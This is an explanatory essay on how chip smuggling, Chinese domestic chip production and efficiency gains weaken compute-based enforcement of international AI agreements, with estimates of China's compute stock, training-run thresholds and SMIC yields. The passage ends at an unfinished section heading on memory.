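# How far domestic chips, smuggling and efficiency gains weaken control over AI computing power

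## How control over chips could enforce an agreement on AI

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through computing hardware. Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips running together, and a few companies in a few countries make those chips and the machines that produce them. Whoever can withhold the hardware, or knows where all of it is, has some say over who builds such systems and how large they get. "Compute" means computing power, and can refer to a stock of chips or an amount of arithmetic. The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP.

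Control over chips matters most for agreements between states that do not trust each other. Suppose the United States and China promised not to train any system above a certain size until both had agreed on safety tests. Each would want proof that the other was keeping the promise. A trained AI model gives inspectors little to check, because it is a file that is easy to copy. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects made in known factories. Three developments make this harder: China's production of its own AI chips, the smuggling of chips that the United States restricts, and methods that reach the same capability with less computing. How much each one weakens enforcement depends on how the agreement uses chips.

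### From design to data centre

An AI chip begins as a design for a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Nvidia, an American company, dominates this step. It has over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip most AI runs on), according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). China's leading designer is Huawei, whose AI chips are called Ascend.

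Nvidia has no factory to make its dies, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced AI chips, that foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. Foundries sort their production lines by process node, a generation of manufacturing with a name such as "7 nm". The number once gave the size of the smallest features on the chip. It no longer matches any physical measurement, but a smaller number still means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. At nodes of 10 nm and below, TSMC held about 90% of the contract market in 2020 and Samsung the other 10%, according to Sastry and colleagues. SMIC, the main Chinese foundry, makes most of Huawei's chips.

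A foundry uses light to print the circuit onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer, and the machines that do this are the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), while newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), whose much shorter wavelength draws finer lines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. China can buy or service some DUV machines but no EUV machines. It can still make some advanced chips, because a factory can expose the same layer several times with DUV to print finer patterns than a single exposure allows, but this adds steps and causes more defects. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Blablová and Rahman (2025) compared reported yields, the share of manufactured dies that work, and found that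 at 7 nm they were below 50% at SMIC and 90% at TSMC. The comparison is rough because yield also varies with the design of the chip.

Besides lithography machines, a chip factory needs machines that deposit thin films, etch them and check the result for faults. The main suppliers of these other machines are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. All of this equipment needs spare parts and visits from engineers, which gives the supplier's government some control over a factory even after the sale.

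The finished logic die needs memory that can supply data fast enough for large AI models. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with stacks of memory chips placed right beside the die. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. A separate step, called advanced packaging, joins the die and the memory stacks on a common base. TSMC does most of this packaging for Nvidia.

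After that the chain widens, because many firms build servers, typically with eight AI chips in each, and sell them through distributors worldwide. It narrows somewhat at the data centre, since a few large cloud companies own much of the world's AI hardware and rent it out by the hour.

A chokepoint is a step that so few firms can perform that denying access to it stops or slows everyone downstream. EUV lithography is the clearest case, followed closely by leading-edge fabrication and HBM. These chokepoints sit in several countries, so the United States does not control them alone, though it extends its reach by claiming authority over foreign goods that depend on American technology. How quickly enforcement takes effect depends on the chokepoint. Refusing someone a lithography machine affects the chips they will make years from now, while switching off a rented server affects them the same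 day.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, set out the standard form of the argument in February 2024. They credit T. Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to see the point. Building AI systems takes data, algorithms and compute, all of which require skilled people. Sastry and colleagues compared these inputs on four properties and found that compute scores high on every one: outsiders can detect it, an owner can exclude others from it, anyone can quantify it, and few firms supply it.

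Detection relies on the size of data centres and the electricity they use. A cluster of 20,000 H100s (the 2022 Nvidia chip that is the field's yardstick) draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded roughly 100 megawatts in 2023. A state could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer when they wrote. Developers might also learn to spread one training run across many smaller sites. Satellite images do not show what the machines inside a data centre are computing, so the owner would have to report that or allow an inspection.

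Hardware differs from ideas most in how easily people can be denied its use. Once someone has published an algorithm, a government cannot withdraw it. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the failed American attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. A chip, however, can do only so much work at a time, and whoever holds it can unplug it. But the holder may not be the government that approved the sale. In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the rule did not expressly cover a data centre in, say, Malaysia that bought the chips lawfully and rented out their computing time to a Chinese company. So Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them, and the data centre owners who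 could cut off their access had a financial reason not to.

Quantity is the least contested of the four properties. Inspectors can count chips, and each model has a published speed, memory and networking capacity. The newest American rule, of November 2026, sets a limit in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 15,800 TPP, so the rule's limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. TechCrunch puts it at about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. TPP does not measure how well the chips work together in practice, so two stocks of chips with equal TPP can differ a good deal in what they can train.

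The concentration of supply supports the other three properties, but it is also the one most likely to fade, and Sastry and colleagues warned that it could change. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman found that the best Chinese chip had gone from about a tenth of the speed of its best foreign rival in 2018 to about a third. They still expected China to stay at least one hardware generation behind and at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade, mainly because it could not make enough chips. Supply was therefore still concentrated when they wrote, but an agreement on AI might have to last longer than the lead they described.

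### Denial, the chip inventory and the compute cap

Sastry and colleagues list a dozen ways to use compute in governance, and say they disagree about which would be desirable. Most discussion of an agreement between rival states concerns three ways to use control over compute. These depend on different things, so it is a mistake to group them together as "chip controls", as people often do.

Denial means withholding chips, chipmaking tools or computing services from a state or firm. Used to enforce an agreement, it is a conditional threat to stop supplies if the other side breaks its promises. The more the other side depends on those supplies, the stronger the threat. A cut-off would hurt China badly if it got most of its AI compute from suppliers under American influence and needed years to replace them, but would have little effect if it could make the chips at home or have them smuggled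 in.

Even against a country that depends on foreign chips, a cut-off has limits. It stops new deliveries, but the country can keep using the chips it already has until they wear out. Rented computing is different because the owner can end access at once, so China is more exposed to a cut-off if it rents computing abroad than if it buys chips. A government that already denies a rival all chips and rented computing to keep it behind has nothing left to withhold as a penalty for breaking an agreement.

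The weaker side can also reduce its dependence. Nvidia held about 90% of China's market for AI chips before the controls. In May 2025 its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, put the share at 50%. He was lobbying Washington for permission to sell more, so the figure suited his case, but the share had clearly fallen. When Washington later allowed a better chip to be sold, Beijing restricted imports of it to push companies towards domestic processors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Sastry and colleagues had listed this kind of decoupling as a risk, because controls give the target a reason to stop needing the supplier.

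A chip inventory records where the relevant chips are and who holds them, so that inspectors can check compliance. Sastry and colleagues include an international registry of AI chips among their proposals. Under such a registry, each factory would report every advanced chip it finished, each owner would report what it held and where, and inspectors would visit a sample of sites to check that the two sets of records matched. Any chip that a factory had reported but no owner had declared would have to be explained.

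This procedure doesn't require one side to depend on the other. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Sastry and colleagues mention as a precedent for regulating the inputs to a dangerous technology, has many members with large chemical industries. It works without first stopping them from making chemicals, because they declare their relevant plants and stocks and let inspectors in. Similarly, an inventory could be accurate even if China made all its own AI chips, as long as it declared its factories and existing stocks and let inspectors visit both.

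Denial requires friendly countries to control the chokepoints in the supply chain, while an inventory requires only that there be few chokepoints, so that inspectors have few places to watch. A handful of advanced factories in China would therefore suit an inventory about as well as a handful in Taiwan. An undeclared factory, or chips stockpiled before the count began, would ruin the inventory. Smuggling matters for the same reason, since smuggled chips have false papers.

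The third use is the compute cap, an agreed upper limit on the FLOP used in one training run or on the number of chips gathered in one place. Enforcing a cap requires something like an inventory of chips, because inspectors have to know where the large clusters are before they can judge what those clusters could do. It also requires some assurance about how the chips are used. Sastry and colleagues discuss proposals to physically limit the links between chips, so that nobody can join them into a cluster large enough for a forbidden run, and to require several parties to consent before a risky run can start.

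China's domestic chip production does not rule out a cap in principle, but it makes an agreement harder to reach. If the cap relies on features inside the chip, Huawei would have to build them into its Ascend chips, as Nvidia would into its own, and each side would want to examine the other's designs. Algorithmic efficiency threatens a cap more directly, because newer methods need less compute to reach the same measured performance. A FLOP limit that rules out a dangerous system this year may permit an equally dangerous one a few years later. The parties would then have to keep lowering the limit and renegotiate each time.

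A serious objection to agreed measures is that an inventory or a cap can expose a violation but cannot punish it. While China depends on foreign chips, the other side can punish cheating by cutting off its supply. Once China no longer depends on them, the other side would have to find another penalty, either tariffs or its own return to unlimited training. Both sides could still check compliance, but whether checking is enough depends on whether both governments want the agreement to last.

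### American controls from October 2022 to December 2026

The United States has used its control over chips to deny China the most advanced ones, without any agreement to enforce. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and told applicants to expect refusal. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with the links between chips slowed to just under the limit. In October 2023 BIS changed the limits to cover the H800 and extended the controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20.

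In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because a factory that manages to make logic dies without EUV machines still needs HBM to turn them into useful AI chips. A month later, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of tiered licences. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

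In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 to China, which froze large orders from Chinese companies. In July Nvidia announced that it would get the licences after all. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a considerably stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. Licence applications for chips of that class had been expected to be refused, but a formal rule on 15 January 2026 made them subject to case-by-case review. One of the rule's conditions was that shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to customers in the United States. The permission never covered Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

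The US tightened its policy again in November 2026, this time on rented computing. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since the 19th, requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that supplies significant computing to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than the 12 million TPP worked out above. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to "linked" data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between two networked buildings. Any future compute cap would need a clause of this kind. The rule itself is not a cap in the sense used here, because it binds only one side's companies and that side did not agree to it.

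The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a raised risk of diversion. Diversion means moving a restricted chip out of its declared supply chain to a buyer who may not lawfully have it. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters file reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (1 December 2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as now needing licences. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

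At the start of December 2026, the controls are tighter than they were in the summer, but not settled. BIS is taking comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. BIS also maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been unlawful since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls this contestable, and writers in the National Law Review treat it with open amusement. Washington permits sales of the H200 to China, but Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the chip there and gave no reason.

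A government that plans to enforce an AI agreement by withholding chips has to consider what the other side can withhold in return. On 17 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, promised greater cooperation on AI. China had earlier suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later that month.

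## What to measure: shares, stocks and the compute a violator needs

Leaked chips can badly weaken one use of control over computing power and hardly affect another, so each use needs its own measure of erosion. Denial should be measured by how much compute China has compared with the United States and how many months it lags behind. An inventory should be measured by the number of chips missing from the record, and China's total hardly matters. For a compute cap, inspectors have to compare the number of chips they cannot see with the number a forbidden training run would need. Both are absolute numbers, so the size of the world's stock is irrelevant.

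People often use a figure suited to one of these purposes to settle an argument about another. China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, which is reassuring to a US official who wants American companies to stay ahead. It is less reassuring to an inspector, because that tenth was about two million H100s at the end of 2025, and a few hundred are enough to break the strictest proposed cap.

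### The H100-equivalent and its faults

Chip counts are a poor measure of computing power because a new AI chip can be many times as fast as an old one. Between 2022 and June 2026, China received about 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays data from Epoch AI. Analysts therefore convert chip stocks into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total rated peak speed. Epoch AI does this by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

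*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses 16-bit numbers instead. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, and it includes a full draft treaty to do so. The two definitions usually agree, because most AI chips, like the H100, are about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

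Manufacturers also publish "sparse" speeds, which assume the chip can skip half the arithmetic and are therefore twice the "dense" speeds in Epoch's count. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* gives the sparse speed for Nvidia's H200, 4 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. Using that figure in an H100e calculation would count every H200 twice.

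Even a correct H100e figure leaves out memory speed, among other things. Tom's Hardware lists two Huawei chips, the Ascend 950PR and the 950DT, with the same peak speed, so each counts as about half an H100e. But the 950DT's memory can supply 4.0 terabytes of data per second, and the 950PR's only 1.6. A chip running a trained model has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory repeatedly, so the 950DT is probably much better for that work.

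Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for Epoch AI that measures how well chips run trained models (inference), taking account of memory and the links between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, used this index to show that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while its peak 8-bit speed had grown only 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the capacity to run agents but only half of the peak speed, according to a Russian trade-press article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Chinese companies can get Blackwell chips only by smuggling them or renting them abroad, so China's share of the world's H100e probably overstates its share of the capacity to run agents. The index does not account for the quality of a chip's software. In a test with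 a real model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 reached about half the throughput predicted from the index.

An H100e total also adds up chips regardless of where they are. Two thousand chips with fast links in one building can train a model that the same chips spread across 250 offices could train only slowly, if at all. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, tries to correct for this by counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as usable for training the most advanced models. By its count, computing rented abroad makes up about a fifth of China's total supply but a third of its supply in such clusters, because the rented chips are in larger clusters than the domestic ones.

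Despite these faults, H100e is the best common unit, partly because peak speeds are public and the other properties are hard to combine into one number. Scher and colleagues accept it because they think memory and the other properties matter less than operations per second, though they add a separate limit on memory. When H100e is used to compare countries in a race, it probably overstates China's computing power. That error is less of a problem for an inspector, because it leads to overestimates of what hidden chips could do.

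### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI published three figures in 2026 that seem to contradict one another. At the start of April, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5%. At the end of April, *Diversion and resale* gave a central estimate of smuggled compute equal to about a third of China's total. In October, Epoch found that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to the summary in *Geopolitics of AI*.

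The 5% is a share of ownership at the end of 2025. It covers the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies bought lawfully, and excludes smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports this from Epoch's data as 1.12 million chips out of 20.2 million. The paper calls the units chips, but they are almost certainly H100 equivalents (H100e), because Epoch estimates that Google has about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total.

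Epoch's central estimate for smuggling up to the same date is 660,000 H100e. Adding these to the lawful 1.12 million gives China 1.78 million. Smuggled chips make up 37% of that, or roughly the third that Epoch mentions. The world total stays at 20.2 million because Epoch counts chips when the manufacturer sells them, so smuggled chips are already included under their first buyers. China's share rises from 5.5% to about 9%. Epoch is 90% confident that the smuggled total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million, which would put China's share between 7% and 13%.

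The 10% is a share by location. Epoch derived it from customs records and data on Chinese production, and it covers chips delivered from 2022 to June 2026. Such a count can include smuggled chips that a count of lawful buyers misses. For example, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The count may also include chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. Its later end date probably lowers the figure, since the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill. So the 5% and the 10% are compatible, and smuggling plausibly explains most of the gap.

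None of the three figures includes the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* included it and estimated China's total at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e in the spring of 2026, with more than a third of that rented. Subtracting the rented share leaves at most about 1.9 million H100e, close to the 1.78 million worked out above. The agreement is encouraging, but the two counts are not independent because they rely on many of the same news reports and company disclosures.

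The choice between these figures can determine whether China exceeds a proposed limit. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, proposed holding China's total AI compute to 10% of American capacity. By location, China is already above that limit, because it has 10% of the world's compute and America has 72%, which puts China at about 14% of the American total. By lawful ownership, China is below the limit, because it owns 5.5% of the world's compute and the five largest American cloud and internet companies alone own over 70%, which puts China at less than 8% of the American total. Moolenaar's proposal also takes account of memory and networking, which would change China's figure again.

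A share is easier to interpret when converted into a time lag. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total American stock grows at the same rate, a country with half as much compute is nine months behind, and one with an eighth is 27 months behind. China, with about a seventh, would be a little over two years behind. Its lag in model capabilities is probably shorter than this hardware lag, as ChinaTalk notes, because a follower can learn from the leader's published methods, train on the outputs of its models or steal the models.

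ChinaTalk measures the effect of a new restriction in a similar way, as "months of compute delay". If a restriction makes Chinese companies reach some level of compute in June instead of March, the delay is three months. This measure suits denial better than a share does, because it compares China's compute with what China would have had without the restriction. A measure of the threat of a cut-off would count only the compute that another government can stop, which excludes chips that China already holds or makes itself.

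### Chips missing from the record

An inventory needs to include the number of chips that nobody can account for, and in public data that number is large. Koopmanschap and Barten find that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e in Epoch's count have a named company as owner. China as a whole has another 1.12 million. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these chips, and estimate that about a million would remain untraced.

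An inventory also has to record where chips are, not just who owns them, because inspectors have to find them. Outsiders can currently name the owners of most AI chips but can locate only a small share. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers sites that house about 15% of the world's stock. Epoch set out to find only the biggest and most visible sites, and a government that could demand sales records and electricity bills would do much better.

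Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips", whatever proportion of the total they make up. They are replying to some people's argument that an agreement could ignore existing chips because new ones will soon outnumber them. A million missing H100e would be 5% of a stock of 20 million and 1% of a stock of 100 million, but could train the same models in either case, at least until they wore out.

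### How many chips a training run takes

To judge whether a hidden stock threatens a cap, one has to convert chips into FLOP:

FLOP available = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A reasonable figure for a large training run is 40%. An H100 peaks at 989 × 10¹² operations per second, so at 40% utilisation it delivers about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

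If a leading developer used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on one training run, that would be about a hundred times the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. At 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP per H100e, the run would need about 163,000 H100e. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training, would need only about 325.

Both numbers depend on the assumptions. At 30% utilisation, the smaller run needs 433 chips. The length of the run matters more, because a violator can use fewer chips for longer. 80 H100e would complete the same run in a year. The formula also assumes the chips can work together. Chips scattered over many sites would spend more time idle, which lowers utilisation and raises the number needed.

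The proposed caps differ widely. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set a limit on training. Besides the proposal by Scher and colleagues, these were Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The last column of the table applies the formula to each limit, with the same 40% and 90 days.

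| Training compute (FLOP) | What the proposals would do above this level | H100e needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues: require approval and monitoring | 3 |
| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues: ban further training of existing models | 33 |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues: ban training of new models | 325 |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues: ban training | 3,250 |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre: ban training | 325,000 |

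The proposals also differ in what they count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that experts disagree on whether a threshold should cover only a model's initial training or also later training and use. Scher and colleagues count all training but not use, and set a lower limit for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. They call their numbers guesses that would need further study.

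Their draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored site, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. They argue that this would make an illegal run on unmonitored chips impossibly slow. That is true for a new model, since 16 H100e would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But the same chips would reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit for further training of an existing model, in six months, and would pass the level that requires approval in less than three weeks. The hardware limit therefore protects the main ban much better than it protects the limit on further training or the approval requirement.

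### One leak, two verdicts

The estimated 660,000 smuggled H100e are about 3% of the world's stock. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped three times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Smuggling on this scale helps Chinese companies considerably, but it does not bring China level with the United States. The smuggled chips matter more when measured against these thresholds. A single Chinese developer with all of them in one place could carry out four runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at once, although the chips are actually spread among many buyers.

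Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same chips could carry out about 2,000 forbidden training runs at once. If inspectors found 99.9% of the chips, the remaining 660 could still carry out two. The problem grows every year because better training methods let the same number of chips train a more capable model.

This comparison assumes that the smuggled chips stay hidden. Smuggling them into China broke American law, but selling them there is legal, and many are probably in ordinary commercial data centres. If the Chinese government signed an agreement and meant to keep it, it could order the owners to declare their chips. The danger would then be the small fraction that someone, perhaps the government itself, chose not to declare.

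That fraction is harder to find under a lower cap. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot a data centre of about 10,000 H100e, which draws 10 megawatts and needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. Their evidence is a single study, in which a classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100e fit into a 12-metre container. They think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could escape notice if its owner tried to hide it.

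A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP lies above this whole range, at least for a violator who wants to finish quickly, while one of 10²⁴ FLOP would fit into four containers and cost about $10 million in chips. The caps of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore be far easier to police, but they protect people only if dangerous systems take more compute than that. Scher and colleagues set their own cap so low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system takes.

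## Estimating how many AI chips China can make

Huawei will probably produce about 880,000 H100e in 2026, according to an analysis that Epoch AI had published by early September. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese AI chip production, which implies a national total of about 1.1 million H100e. Nvidia makes that much in under three weeks, but the total is more than half of the 1.8 million H100e that China had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

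Outsiders cannot count the chips as they leave the factory, so analysts work forward from the materials. An AI chip needs both logic dies and memory, and whichever runs out first sets the output:

chips = the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip), × the share that survives packaging

Analysts then convert the result into H100e. At present memory runs out first, by a wide margin.

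### Wafers and working dies

SMIC prints Huawei's dies with immersion DUV machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A single exposure can print circuits of the 28 nm class. To print finer circuits, SMIC splits the pattern for one layer into several coarser patterns and prints them in turn, so that the lines of one fall between the lines of another. This method reaches the 7 nm class and, with more exposures, roughly 5 nm. Repeated exposure causes defects because the patterns must align to within a few nanometres. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is half the density of the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay about the same until 2030.

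Estimates of SMIC's capacity come from outside analysts. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that SMIC could make 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these figures conservative. Huawei is also building its own factories, and some reports suggest that these could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. These factories would be hard to inventory because Huawei works through a growing network of shell companies.

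The next step is to work out how many dies on each wafer function. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the share of dies without one is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D the average number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 mm², and assumes that 70% of these dies work. D is then −ln(0.7) ÷ 137, or about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. With the same D, only 12% of dies with an area of 800 mm² would work. The table applies the formula to Huawei's two latest AI chips as well, each of which joins two dies in one package. It assumes a standard 300 mm wafer.

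| Die | Area | Share that works | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% | 320 |
| Ascend 950 (2026) | 400 mm² | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 665 mm² | 18% | 14 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 mm² | 12% | 8 |

These results depend heavily on the assumption that 70% of phone dies work. If only half did, the estimated share of working Ascend 950 dies would drop from 35% to 13%. But the formula ignores that chipmakers often rescue a flawed die by switching off the damaged part.

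The table helps to explain why the Ascend 950 is slower on paper than the earlier 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire read the drop in speed as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make advanced AI chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to get more working ones. The two explanations are compatible, since a factory with many defects gains the most from small dies. By the table's figures, one wafer provides the dies for 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs, so making 950s yields more than twice as much compute per wafer, even though each chip is slower.

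Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types. If SMIC made that many Ascend 950s and a fifth of the packages failed, it would need about 6,000 wafers a month, or a tenth of its estimated capacity. At the pessimistic yield of 13%, it would need just over a quarter of that capacity. SMIC also has to make phone chips and AI chips for Huawei's competitors, but it has plenty of capacity left for them. Large errors in the estimates of either capacity or yield would therefore hardly change the estimate for 2026.

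### Dies from TSMC

Huawei's past output is weaker evidence of what SMIC can do than it appears, because TSMC made many of the dies in Taiwan. US rules bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese firms, but in 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in total.

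They also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, mostly the two-die 910C. Those chips contain at most 2.2 million dies. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have needed up to about 2.8 million, so TSMC's dies alone could have supplied every Ascend shipped in both years. The shipments are therefore consistent both with Patel and colleagues' belief that SMIC was making large numbers of dies by 2025 and with McGuire's view that it may have made few or none. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026, after which Huawei's output should be a much clearer guide to what SMIC can make.

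They suspect that Huawei still uses shell companies to get other parts from TSMC, including network switches and the general-purpose processors for its servers. If so, SMIC has more capacity left to make Ascend chips.

### Lithography machines made in China

SMIC's capacity depends on imported machines. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) provides the main evidence that China could replace the most advanced of them. In early 2025, a team of former ASML engineers finished a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The team was salvaging parts from old ASML machines and could not obtain optics like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

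A first working chip is a long way from mass production. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips came in 2019. If China moved twice as fast, a prototype from 2025 would lead to commercial chips in 2034. It might be even faster, because it already knows that the method works and has hired people who know how to do it.

News from the autumn of 2026 gives little reason to expect it sooner. Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). In October the startup Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype light source, without switching it on, and claimed an output of 15 watts. ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts for commercial production in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*.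 The real gap is probably wider, because Langdao seems to measure the light where the plasma emits it, while ASML measures what is left further along. Langdao needs another three to five years to commercialise its technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, and a light source is only one part of the machine.

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. An estimate of China's chip output up to 2030 can therefore safely leave out EUV.

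Chinese immersion DUV machines are much closer to use. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has started mass production and plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. The machines still need testing and fall well short of ASML's. ASML ships about 130 immersion machines a year, and the Chinese ones still contain some critical Japanese components, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*.

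*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, presents these machines as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that predicted in June that China would not make immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. But 25 machines in two years is less than a tenth of what ASML makes in the same time, so the forecast may still prove right. For now, the machines mainly protect China in case foreign supplies are cut off.

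### Memory: the stockpile, smuggling and CXMT

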